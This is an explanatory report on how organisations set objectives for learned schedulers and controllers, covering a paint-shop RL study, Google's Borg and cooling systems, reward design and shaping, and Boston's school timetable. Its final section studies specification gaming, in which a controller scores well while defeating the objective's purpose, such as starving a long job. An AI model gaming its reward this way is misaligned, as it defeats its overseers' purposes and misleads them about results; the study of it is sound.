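# Governing learned schedulers in production: how organisations set, enforce and withdraw a controller's objectives

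## What is a learned controller, and where is one in charge today?

A scheduler is a program that decides which task runs where, when and with what resources. Operating systems, data centres, factories and ride-hailing services all use them. Engineers have traditionally written the decision rules by hand and tuned them over years. In a learned controller, the rules come from training or automated search instead. The organisation that runs it still decides the goal, but expresses it as a number to maximise or a test to pass, and a computer then finds behaviour that scores well. Governing such a controller means choosing the number or test, keeping the controller within limits that this measure may not express, and taking control back when the results go wrong.

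### A paint shop, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In a factory that sprays metal parts with coloured powder, parts arrive at irregular intervals, each with a colour and a due date, and wait for one of two spray cabins. Every change of colour means cleaning a cabin, which takes time and wastes powder. A supervisor who always sprays the most urgent part next will spend much of the day cleaning. Waiting to collect a long run of yellow parts reduces the cleaning but causes missed deadlines. Factories commonly choose the next part using dispatching rules such as "earliest due date" or "minimum setup time" (the part that needs the least cleaning). These rules are heuristics, which means they are simple and work well but are not guaranteed to be optimal.

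In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026) simulated a line like this, modelled on a real plant. They trained controllers to choose what to spray through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score.

The state is what the controller observes when it makes a decision. In the coating study it is a list of 121 values, which cover the colours and due dates of up to ten waiting parts, the condition of the stations before and after the cabins, the colour loaded in each cabin and the number of parts in the whole system. An action is something the controller can do. In this study it has five actions, which are to wait or to pick one of four colours and send the most urgent part of that colour next. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions.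 Here it is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

The reward is the number that training is meant to maximise over time. Kröger and colleagues built theirs from three penalties: a delay penalty that accumulates over unfinished parts, with a weight of 5; setup time, with a weight of 0.6; and deviation from the due date, with a weight of 0.4, where early completion counts half as much as late. They chose the weights by judgement. They tracked unfinished parts because a controller could otherwise keep its setup time low by producing nothing.

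Training is a loop in which the simulator presents a state, the policy picks an action, and the simulator runs to the next decision and returns a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make choices that brought more reward more likely. The aim is to maximise total reward over many steps, usually with later rewards discounted a little, because cleaning a cabin now may bring a benefit only over the next several parts. Kröger and colleagues ran 60 simulation processes in parallel to gather enough experience.

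They compared two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN), with dispatching rules at loads from about 75% to 140% of capacity. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Setup time per part | Deviation from due date | Parts not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.71 | 1,144 | 53.95 |
| DQN | 43.02 | 940 | 144.8 |
| Minimum setup time, once 5 parts wait | 50.15 | 1,112 | 61.47 |
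| Minimum setup time, once 30 parts wait | 40.20 | 6,283 | 180.2 |
| Earliest due date | 83.17 | 1,489 | 72.94 |

PPO gave the best balance. DQN came closest to the due dates but left more than two and a half times as many parts unfinished as PPO, although both trained on the same line with the same reward. The reward weights an organisation sets evidently do not determine the controller's behaviour on their own. Kröger and colleagues also warn that small changes to the training settings can alter performance considerably, and they did not search for the best settings.

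### Three kinds of discovered behaviour

In the coating study, training produced a neural network. Its rule is stored in thousands of numbers that nobody can usefully read, so people have to judge the network mostly by what it does.

Automated search can also produce ordinary source code. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with a large language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the simulator, benchmark or test that scores candidates. The system then repeatedly draws earlier programs from a database, asks the language model to modify them, and compiles and scores the results. It returns only the best correct programs to the database, while keeping some variety in features such as length and complexity. AlphaEvolve found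 a scoring rule for Borg, the program that assigns work to Google's servers, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also refined a rule for reorganising stored data in Spanner, a Google database, which cut surplus writing to disk by 20%. Both figures are the company's own.

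In a more cautious arrangement, people write the scheduler's logic and a learned model supplies it with a forecast. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes one inside Borg. Customers ask Google for virtual machines, slices of a server that behave like whole computers. For each request, Borg lists the physical servers, or hosts, that have room and meet every hard requirement. It then ranks them by a series of scores in strict order, using each score only to break ties in the ones before it. The score for tight packing comes near the end, so that it cannot override other business goals.

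Google wants some hosts to be empty, because very large virtual machines need them and engineers can update them without disturbing anyone. A host empties only when its last virtual machine exits, so good placement depends on how long each one will run. Predicting this only once, at the start, is risky because a single mistake can keep a host occupied. Suppose a model mistakes a long-running virtual machine for a short-lived one 1% of the time. If Borg puts 70 supposedly short-lived ones on a host, the chance that at least one will stay for months is 1 − 0.99^70, or slightly more than half.

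Ling and colleagues therefore trained a model that can update its forecast while the virtual machine runs. In their example, a group of similar virtual machines has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days at launch. One that has already run for a day is expected to run for four more days, and one that has run for a week is expected to run for ten more, because the short-lived members of the group have exited by then. An algorithm called NILAS (non-invasive lifetime aware scheduling) adds these updated forecasts to Borg's existing scoring and favours hosts whose virtual machines should all exit at about the same time. Only the forecast is learned, since people wrote the preference for those hosts.

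Google compiles the model into the Borg program itself because separate prediction servers would also have run on Borg. A failure among them could then have brought down the scheduler that relied on their predictions (Worah and Maas, 2025, *Solving virtual machine puzzles*).

### Which controllers keep learning after release

Code from an evolutionary search does not change until engineers run the search again and release the result. Google periodically retrains the lifetime model behind NILAS on recent data, then tests and ships each new version together with a regular Borg release.

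Organisations update reinforcement-learning systems at widely different intervals. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) retrained their cooling controller every day on all the data collected so far. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) reports that Alibaba retrains DeepStock, which orders stock for its Tmall shopping platform, roughly every six weeks on the latest ninety days of data. Rawat also reports that the ride-hailing company DiDi updates the values that guide its matching of drivers to riders every ten seconds, while the system is running.

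A test of one frozen copy may not show how a controller behaves in operation, which matters to anyone who has to approve one. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-tested a published controller that adds and removes copies of a software service as demand changes. The original, which learns as it runs, had a cost of 204.1 in the test, compared with 608.9 for a frozen copy.

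### Two senses of "production"

"Production" can mean the live software system that users depend on or the manufacture of goods. Learned controllers are used in both, and the governance problem is much the same. Scheduling on Borg involves a trade-off between packing work tightly and spreading it out so that one failure does not take everything down. In the paint shop, the trade-off is between cleaning and punctuality. In each case somebody must turn competing aims into something a program can optimise, and the program then makes far more decisions than people could check one by one.

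Physical work does leave less room for correction. An operator can restart a misplaced computing job, with some loss, but cannot undo the spraying of a part. Factories also rely on people to notice what the rule leaves out. In an example from Kröger and colleagues, the station that finishes blue parts breaks down. Human controllers would stop the cabins from spraying more blue, whereas a dispatching rule may carry on until the waiting area holds nothing else it can use.

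### What is in charge now

| System | What it decides | Kind | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILAS, Google | Host for each virtual machine | Hand-written scoring with learned forecasts | Fleet-wide | 2.3–9.2 percentage points more empty hosts |
| DeepStock, Alibaba | Stock orders | Reinforcement learning | Fleet-wide | Stock held one to two days less, no more shortages |
| DiDi dispatch | Which driver serves which rider | Learned values inside a conventional matching program | Live as main dispatcher in one international market | Driver income up 1.3% in a five-city test |
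| Trane cooling plants | Equipment settings | Reinforcement learning | Live trial, two sites | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Coating line | Next colour to spray | Reinforcement learning | Simulation only | Best overall balance against dispatching rules |

NILAS has run in Google's data centres since early 2024. Worah and Maas equate each extra percentage point of empty hosts with about 1% of a cluster's capacity, so even the low end of the range is worth having. Ling and colleagues use "LAVA" both for their whole approach, which they describe as running in production, and for a more radical algorithm that places short-lived virtual machines beside long-lived ones to fill the gaps. Worah and Maas distinguish the two, and the further gain of about 0.4 points that they report for the radical algorithm comes from simulation. The 4.5% cut in disruptive moves that they expect from a companion algorithm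 for maintenance also comes from simulation.

Rawat considers DeepStock the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation, with more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. However, the evidence comes from Alibaba, which selected the products for its first pilot and compared the full rollout with a simulation of what the old system would have done. DiDi's gains were concentrated in larger cities, and income in the smallest markets was flat or slightly down.

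The cooling trials were small, but the comparison was fair. Luo and colleagues, working with the building-management company Trane, alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's own rules, so that both met similar weather. Each trial lasted about three months, in mild seasons when plants have spare capacity and more energy to save, so the percentages are a poor guide to a full year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that another deployment, in a working data centre, saved 14–21%. The published results for Microsoft's SOL, a framework for programs that learn to manage a cloud server's resources, come from experiments, not a fleet-wide rollout.

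These cases are exceptions, since most production schedulers are still hand-tuned. Khilji and colleagues find that, after more than a decade of research, reinforcement learning is not in production at scale for running distributed software services. Kubernetes, the most widely used program for this job, by default compares a single measure of load with a threshold to decide how many copies of a service to run. Google's Autopilot, which also adjusts resources to demand, combines recent statistics with a learned recommender, so Khilji and colleagues class it as a heuristic with machine-learning support. In operating systems, the SIGOPS article *LDOS*, by a team that wants to build a learning-directed operating system, traces the processor-scheduling method in current Linux to a proposal from 1995. Kröger and colleagues report that factories in practice rely on dispatching rules and human operators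 together, and their study did not test the learned controller against that combination.

Wins in simulation are more common, but some shrink under a fairer test. When Khilji and colleagues tested the service-scaling controller with measurements that were ten seconds old, it beat the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. Its advantage fell to 23 units against a controller built to match Kubernetes' standard safeguards. With up-to-date measurements, the Kubernetes-style controller had the lower cost.

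### Is Google's data-centre cooling reinforcement learning?

The best-known learned cooling system, Google's, is also the hardest to classify. From 2016 a neural network recommended settings to data centre operators. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) then announced that the system controlled cooling directly, under the operators' supervision. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the recommendations had cut cooling energy by around 40% and that the algorithm now ran cooling at several sites. An operator quoted by ITWeb was struck that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

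CFOtech's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* quotes Google's description of the method. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. An engineer could reasonably call that model-predictive control, an older technique in which a controller forecasts the results of possible actions and chooses again at every step. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, say the reinforcement-learning algorithm in their own trials is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat declines to count the Google system until a public primary source establishes that it uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

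Other writers differ on what counts as a learned controller. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits Google with a rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction from predictive control, and notes that critics faulted the earlier 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) treats predictive control of data-centre cooling as an example of reinforcement learning because the controller learns its model of the plant through safe, random exploration.

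Rawat's caution seems right, given how little Google has published about the controller. The label changes little for governance, because under either description a model learned from data controls a physical plant, with a target and limits set by people. It matters more for counting deployments, because without Google's data centres there is public evidence of reinforcement learning controlling cooling at only a handful of sites.

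## How does an organisation turn its goals into a reward?

A learned controller needs a target that people have set. An organisation usually starts with a goal such as "serve customers on time at low cost", which no program can maximise. Somebody has to decide which measurements will stand for "on time" and "cost", combine them in a formula, and set it up to produce a number after each decision. Each step involves a choice about what matters, though the people making it may not realise this.

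### Choosing what to measure

"On time" could mean few late orders, little total lateness or a short average wait. *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Factory-wide Dynamic Scheduling* (Jang, Klabjan and colleagues, 2024), which has several co-authors from the chip maker Intel, uses the first definition. Each lot, or batch of products, in its model factory scores 1 if it finishes after its due time and 0 otherwise, and the scheduler is meant to minimise the total. Managers can easily calculate and explain this measure. However, a lot that is one minute late scores the same as one that is a week late, so hurrying a lot that is already late does not improve the score.

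A small example shows how much the choice matters. One machine has ten jobs waiting and can run one at a time. Nine take a minute each and the tenth takes ten minutes. If the machine runs the short jobs first, they finish at minutes 1 to 9 and the long job finishes at minute 19. If it runs the long job first, that job finishes at minute 10 and the short ones at minutes 11 to 19.

| Measure | Short jobs first | Long job first |
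|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 6.4 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Late jobs, if all are due at minute 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Worst lateness, with the same due time | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time when the last job finishes | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Time when the long job finishes | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |

The first two measures strongly favour running the short jobs first. The next two are the same for both schedules, so training a controller on either would not favour one schedule over the other. The owner of the long job would prefer the second schedule. Choosing the mean is therefore a decision about fairness. It counts every job equally, whatever its size, so minimising it delays the long job by nine minutes to finish each of the other nine ten minutes sooner. If short jobs kept arriving, the same preference could postpone the long one indefinitely.

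### A number for every decision

Nobody can calculate the mean completion time until all the jobs have finished. By then a scheduler may have made thousands of decisions, and a single score at the end does little to show which ones helped. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to spread the score over the decisions. Its research prototype, Decima, schedules jobs on Spark, which divides large data-processing jobs into stages and runs them across many machines. At each decision, Decima's neural network picks the stage to run next and a limit on how many executors (Spark's worker processes) that stage's job may use.

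After the *k*-th decision, Decima receives the reward

r_k = −(t_k − t_{k−1}) × J_k

where t_k is the time of that decision and J_k is the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. In other words, each unfinished job costs one point for every unit of time that it stays.

This works because each job adds one to J from its arrival until it finishes, so a job that spends six minutes in the system adds six to the total penalty. The total penalty is therefore the sum of the times all jobs spend in the system. When all the jobs arrive together, this is the sum of their completion times. Dividing by the number of jobs, which the scheduler cannot change, gives the mean.

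The ten-job example confirms the arithmetic. With the short jobs first, there are ten jobs in the system during the first minute, nine during the second, and so on down to two during the ninth. The long job then runs alone for ten minutes. The penalties add up to 10 + 9 + … + 2 + 10 = 64, or 6.4 per job. With the long job first, all ten jobs stay in the system for ten minutes, for a penalty of 100. The nine short jobs then add 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45, which brings the total to 145, or 14.5 per job.

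In a working cluster new jobs keep arriving, so the penalty has no final total. Mao and colleagues therefore train Decima to minimise the average penalty per unit of time, which is the average number of jobs in the system. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, L = λW, where L is the average number of jobs in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the average time a job spends there. The scheduler cannot change λ, so it can lower L only by lowering W. In one test, jobs arrived every 45 seconds on average, and Decima's mean completion time was 65.4 seconds, compared with 91.2 seconds for the best hand-tuned heuristic. These times correspond to about 1.5 and 2.0 jobs in the system.

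Decima's behaviour depended on the objective it was given. When Mao and colleagues trained it to minimise mean completion time, it favoured small jobs. In a simulation based on records from Alibaba's clusters, it gave the smallest fifth of jobs 39% more of the executors with the largest memory than a strong competing heuristic did. This left some memory unused but cleared the queue faster. When they trained it to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last job in a batch finishes, it no longer prioritised finishing any job early, and many jobs finished together at the end of the batch. Somebody running a small query would wait much longer with the second version, although both versions met their objectives.

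Mao and colleagues also suggest penalising each missed deadline heavily, to teach the scheduler to meet deadlines, or basing the reward on the 90th percentile of completion times, to protect the jobs that wait longest. They leave for later research how to minimise the mean completion time while strictly guaranteeing fairness.

Scoring each decision becomes harder when several learned controllers share the work. In the factory model of Jang and colleagues, each controller handles one operation, and each batch passes through a long sequence of operations. A shared reward would make it hard to judge one controller's choices, because punctuality depends on all the others as well. They therefore reward each controller for its own operation. But every operation can then perform well by its own measure while the factory as a whole is badly coordinated, so another learned controller, the leader,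 sets goals for the rest. In their benchmark under the heaviest demand, the combined system cut tardiness by 10.4% on average compared with earlier learned schedulers, which chose among dispatching rules.

### Combining goals that conflict

Decima's reward expresses a single goal, but most organisations have several competing goals. The most common way to combine them is a weighted sum. In the paint shop, suppose a cabin is loaded with yellow and a red part is nearly due. If the cabin continues with yellow, the red part will be 20 minutes late. If it changes colour now, the part will be on time but the cleaning will take 12 minutes. The penalty for each choice could be the minutes of cleaning plus *w* times the minutes of lateness.

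With *w* = 0.5, staying with yellow carries a penalty of 10 and changing carries a penalty of 12, so the controller should stay. With *w* = 0.7, the penalty for staying rises to 14 while the penalty for changing remains 12, so it should change. The decision reverses at *w* = 0.6. The weight sets how much cleaning time the factory will accept to avoid lateness, which at 0.6 is six minutes of cleaning for every ten minutes of lateness. Few supervisors have had to state such a trade-off, which helps to explain why Kröger and colleagues set the weights in their coating study by judgement.

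Weights can also favour some customers over others. If each short job in the ten-job example counts once and the long job counts *w* times, the weighted sum of completion times is 45 + 19*w* with the short jobs first and 135 + 10*w* with the long job first. At *w* = 5 the totals are 140 and 185, so the short jobs should go first. At *w* = 12 they are 273 and 255, so the long job should go first. At *w* = 10, where each job counts in proportion to its length, the totals are equal and the order makes no difference. Treating every job equally and treating every minute of work equally both sound fair, but only the first rule favours leaving the long job until last.

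With a strict priority order, an organisation doesn't have to specify how much of one goal to give up for another. The controller compares options on the most important goal and considers the next goal only when options tie, as Borg does with its scores for hosts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) describes a German household-appliance factory that ranks minimising idle time at the final assembly stations strictly above minimising setup effort at the station that supplies them.

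A strict priority order is clear, but it can lead to extreme choices. If a factory ranks idle time above setup time and measures idle time to the second, a schedule that saves one second of idle time beats one that saves an hour of setup. Strict priorities therefore work best when the higher goals are measured coarsely, so that schedules often tie on them and the lower goals affect the choice.

Strict priority orders are also awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which normally needs a single reward. Fischer and colleagues report that the controller's reward includes setup effort multiplied by a weight, so in training the strict order became a weighted sum. The two rank schedules the same way only if the weight is so small that no possible saving in setup could outweigh the smallest increase in idle time. Suppose a schedule loses 100 points for each minute of idle time and one point for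 each minute of setup. A schedule that adds a minute of idle time but saves 101 minutes of setup would then score better, although the strict order doesn't allow that trade.

The remaining common approach is to optimise one goal and set limits on the others. Jang and colleagues minimise the number of late lots, subject to a cap on how long each machine may spend converting between products or operations in a shift. The model forbids conversion beyond the cap, but within it the only drawback of converting is the machine time used. Managers often find it easier to set a cap than to state how many late lots a minute of conversion is worth, but the cap implies a value. If five more minutes of conversion would have prevented three late lots, the factory has in effect valued those minutes more than delivering the three lots on time. Planners can find the implied value by solving the problem again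 with a slightly higher cap and seeing how much the result improves.

### When nobody can name the price

The cooling trials of Luo and colleagues had one goal, saving energy, subject to limits that protected the occupants and the equipment. The reward was minus the energy the plant consumed in each five-minute step. The team could tolerate small violations of some limits on sensor readings, such as temperatures, so it might have penalised the controller for each violation instead of imposing those limits. The team reports that it was "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". The people running the buildings evidently could not easily supply these values as numbers, though they may have had them in mind.

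The limits were also difficult to specify. Facility managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to define every unacceptable situation mathematically in advance. After many discussions, the team had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some of these depended on values that managers had picked themselves, and at times no action satisfied all the limits. On several other occasions, the engineers noticed Trane's existing controller taking actions that the learned controller would also have chosen if the limits had allowed it, so they worked with Trane to relax the limits.

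Trane's existing rules were a partial record of what the managers accepted, and comparing decisions exposed errors that had not come up in the discussions. Such a comparison takes little effort wherever a trusted controller already exists. But old rules may also contain habits that nobody would defend, so somebody who knows the plant still has to decide which side is right in each disagreement.

Roy's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no single method of specifying a reward suits every application. For drug design, where a useful molecule has to satisfy several requirements, it presents a method that explores the whole range of trade-offs instead of fixing one before training. The same idea can help an organisation that cannot agree on how to weight its goals. Its engineers can calculate the best schedule for each of many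 weightings, and its managers can choose among the results, which are easier to judge than the weights.

### Reward shaping

Sometimes a formula describes the goal correctly but gives a controller too little to learn from. In the appliance factory, one station makes eight types of semi-finished product in lots of 50 and puts them in a buffer of limited size. Four final assembly stations draw on the buffer, each following its own fixed schedule. If the next product on a station's schedule is missing, the station stands idle. The decision that caused the shortage may have come many lots earlier, and until the stock runs out, idle time is zero for good and bad decisions alike.

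Engineers address this problem with reward shaping, which changes the reward so that useful feedback arrives sooner. In the appliance factory, the reward penalises what Fischer and colleagues call criticality. For each product type, this is the demand over the next 24 hours, minus what the buffer already holds, divided by the time the current stock will last. Suppose the factory will need 200 more units of one type. The ratio is 200 ÷ 4 = 50 if the stock will last four hours, and 200 if it will last only one. No station is idle in either case, but the penalty is larger in the second because the stock is closer to running out. Fischer and colleagues report that penalising criticality made training significantly more effective than penalising idle time. The reward also includes a penalty whenever the stock of any type will last less than 30 minutes.

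Shaping carries a risk, because the controller now maximises something other than the original goal. There is one form of it that cannot change which policy is best. In potential-based shaping, engineers choose a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a value according to how promising it looks. When an action takes the system from state *s* to state *s′*, they add to the original reward

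F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number slightly below one by which each step's delay reduces the value of a reward.

The additions cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. The same happens at every later step, so after *T* steps only −Φ(s₀) + γ^TΦ(s_T) remains. The controller's choices can't affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before them. The last term shrinks towards zero over a long run if the potential stays within fixed bounds, and in a run with a definite end, engineers can set the potential of the final state to zero. Every policy's expected total from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

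The criticality penalty does not have this form, because it subtracts points according to the level of criticality at every decision and never returns them. A longer period of low stock therefore lowers the total reward more, even if no station ever waits. The engineers could instead use minus the criticality as the potential. Ignoring the discount, a controller that let criticality rise from 50 to 200 would then lose 150 points and regain them when it refilled the buffer.

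This can change the choice of schedule. Suppose two schedules leave no station idle. The first keeps at least four hours of every product in stock and needs six setup changes. The second lets some stocks fall to one hour but needs only three changes. Under the factory's stated goals the second is better, because the two tie on idle time and it needs less setup. Under the shaped reward the first could score higher, depending on the weights.

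The altered goal may still be closer to what the factory needs. The scheduling model assumes that every processing time is known exactly, so spare stock has no value in it as long as new parts arrive before the old ones run out. In a real plant, machines break down and a planner would want a margin, so the 30-minute threshold could correct an omission in the stated objective. Engineers can check this by judging the trained controller on the factory's original objectives, minutes of idle time and setup effort, as well as on the reward. If the controller scores well on the reward but does worse than a simple rule on the original objectives, the shaped reward has replaced the goal it was meant to serve.

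### Whose goals count?

The people who choose a scheduler's objective are often not the people who live with the schedule. Boston's attempt to reorganise its school day in 2017 is a well-documented case. Its designers used conventional mathematical optimisation rather than a trained policy, but they also had to express a city's goals as something a computer could optimise.

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020), which has two co-authors from the school district, describes a national competition that the district launched in the winter of 2016. The district wanted more efficient bus routes, a better way to model policy changes and a realignment of school start times. Transport took more than 10% of its budget of about $1 billion, and staff planned the routes by hand. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of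 Technology won the competition.

The routing half of the project had the clear objective of using as few buses as possible while respecting limits on walking distance and riding time and meeting the needs of students in wheelchairs. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that their algorithm needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual plan. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to keep the transition smooth. This saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. According to the education news site The 74, the program took 30 minutes to do work that had taken a team of ten 3,000 hours.

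Start times were harder, because they affected costs, health and family life together. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart. Under a 1990 plan, Boston's schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. They were meant to rotate through these times every five years, but never did. Medical evidence had linked early starts to poor sleep and other harm among teenagers, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that their schools start no earlier than 8:30.

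The team could not calculate bus routes for every combination of start times, so they used a proxy that scored each pair of schools by how easily the same buses could serve both at given times. The model could then combine transport costs with other objectives that the community cared about. Optimising the start times could reduce the fleet to 450 buses. The district used the model to compare many scenarios and proposed new times for all 125 schools. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform that gave priority to student health.

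Parents protested, and the district withdrew the new times before they took effect. In January 2019 Bertsimas and colleagues said that the new times were under review at the request of parent groups, and that their own approach remained central to the city's policy on start times.

The team's account gives good reasons why no timetable would have pleased everyone. The parents they surveyed typically preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but preferences varied widely, even within one school. The team plotted the best achievable satisfaction against the number of buses and found that even a slight improvement was expensive. A better choice of weights was therefore unlikely to satisfy most families within the budget.

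Start times were already unequal under the old timetable. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78), and economically disadvantaged high-school students tended to start earlier than others. Withdrawing the reform left these differences in place. Giving the survey more weight would not necessarily have been fairer, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so an objective built on the answers would have given more influence to families who were already better placed to be heard.

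None of this shows that the parents were mistaken. A committee can easily agree to prioritise student health, because it can do so without identifying who will be worse off. Those people become identifiable once there is a timetable, since a later start for teenagers can require an earlier one elsewhere when schools share buses. The routing reform changed the number of buses but not the average ride, whereas the new start times would have changed the mornings of particular families. Those families could compare their loss with a benefit that went mainly to other people's children.

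An organisation can include such losses in the formula before it publishes a schedule. For example, Boston could have capped how far any school's start time might move in one year, or measured the largest loss to any group as well as the overall gain. Either would probably have required more buses, and the trade-off curve could have shown the committee how many. The district continued to use optimisation to compare options. Bertsimas and Delarue report in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that in the summer of 2021 it used a simplified version of their student-assignment algorithm to examine the costs of several scenarios before choosing which schools students would attend that summer.

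## How do controllers exploit a flawed objective?

Boston's new school timetable met its objective, but many families disliked the result. A controller can also fail by scoring well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training and automated search keep whatever scores well, even if a useless behaviour scores higher than a useful one.

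### Gaming, error, drift and unwelcome success

Suppose the paint-shop controller leaves a red part unsprayed until long after its due date. This could be an ordinary error, in which the controller has trained too little and its choice is bad even by its own reward. It could be drift, where conditions have changed since training, perhaps because customers now order more red. It could be gaming, if the lateness penalty applies only to finished parts and a part that never enters a cabin therefore incurs no penalty. Kröger and colleagues prevented this by penalising unfinished parts. Or the controller could be right, because the managers gave cleaning time so much weight that a late red part is a result of their decision.

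| Explanation | Score on the stated objective | Is the purpose served? | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Low | No | Training or forecasts |
| Drift | Usually falls over time | Less than before | Data, and perhaps the policy |
| Specification gaming | High | No | The objective or the evaluator |
| Unwelcome optimum | High | Yes, at a cost somebody objects to | The organisation's choice of goal |

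More training should reduce an ordinary error, but it can make gaming worse because the controller gets better at finding whatever scores well. The score is high both when the controller is gaming the objective and when it has found an unwelcome optimum, so people need to know what the objective was for to tell the two apart. An organisation that recorded only the formula may be unable to tell which has happened.

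### The long job that never runs

The ten-job example shows how close gaming and an unwelcome optimum can be. Suppose the machine has finished the nine one-minute jobs and only the ten-minute job is left. From then on, a new one-minute job arrives at the start of every minute. A job that has started runs to the end. The new arrivals alone are enough to fill all the machine's time.

If the machine always takes the short job, each one finishes just as the next arrives. If it runs the long job, ten short jobs arrive before the long job finishes and an eleventh arrives as it finishes. After that, the machine completes one job a minute but another arrives every minute, so the backlog never shrinks.

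| | Always run the short job | Run the long job now |
|---|---|---|
| Time each new short job spends in the system | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| When the long job finishes | Never | After 10 minutes |
| Jobs in the system, once the numbers settle | 2 | 11 |

Managers might judge the scheduler by the mean completion time of the jobs that finished in the past hour. If the machine always runs one-minute jobs, this mean soon reaches one minute, the lowest possible for such jobs, and stays there. The long job never finishes, so the metric leaves out the case that should worry the managers.

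Decima's reward does not have this fault, because it deducts one point a minute for every job in the system, whether or not the job ever finishes. But postponing the long job forever incurs a total penalty of two points a minute, while running it raises the penalty to eleven points a minute permanently. A controller that minimises the average number of jobs in the system should therefore starve the long job (postpone it indefinitely).

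This happens because every minute of delay adds the same one-point penalty, so the case for running the long job is no stronger after a day than at the start. Penalising the square of each job's time in the system would change that. Once the long job had been there for about an hour, each further minute of delay would add more to the penalty than the permanent backlog does. A hard limit on waiting time is another option.

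The outcome also depends on the load. Suppose short jobs arrive every two minutes instead of every minute. Running the long job still creates a backlog, but the machine clears it within 20 minutes of starting the long job. By then the controller has lost 45 more points than it would have lost by postponing. After that it saves a point a minute because the long job has gone, so it breaks even 65 minutes after starting the job, and running the long job is now the best long-run policy. With the same reward, a controller could treat everyone acceptably in a quiet week and starve somebody in a busy one, and engineers who tested it only in the quiet week would miss the problem.

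Starvation counts as gaming if the organisation used the mean as a proxy for prompt service to everyone. If the organisation simply wanted the lowest possible mean, starving the long job is correct, and the job's owner should complain to the people who chose that goal.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions, such as the true goal and a proxy for it. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one of them and J₂(π) for its total under the other. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

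J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan earns a higher reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns one point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

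The paint shop's choice between a late red part and an extra cleaning reverses at a weight of 0.6. If the factory's true weight is 0.7 and the engineers enter 0.5, the two reward functions rank those options in opposite orders, so this proxy is also hackable.

Skalse and colleagues' main result is that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. They prove that if the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose at random with fixed probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected total is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. Randomised policies can vary those frequencies by tiny amounts, so if two reward functions value the frequencies differently,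 some small adjustment will raise one total and lower the other.

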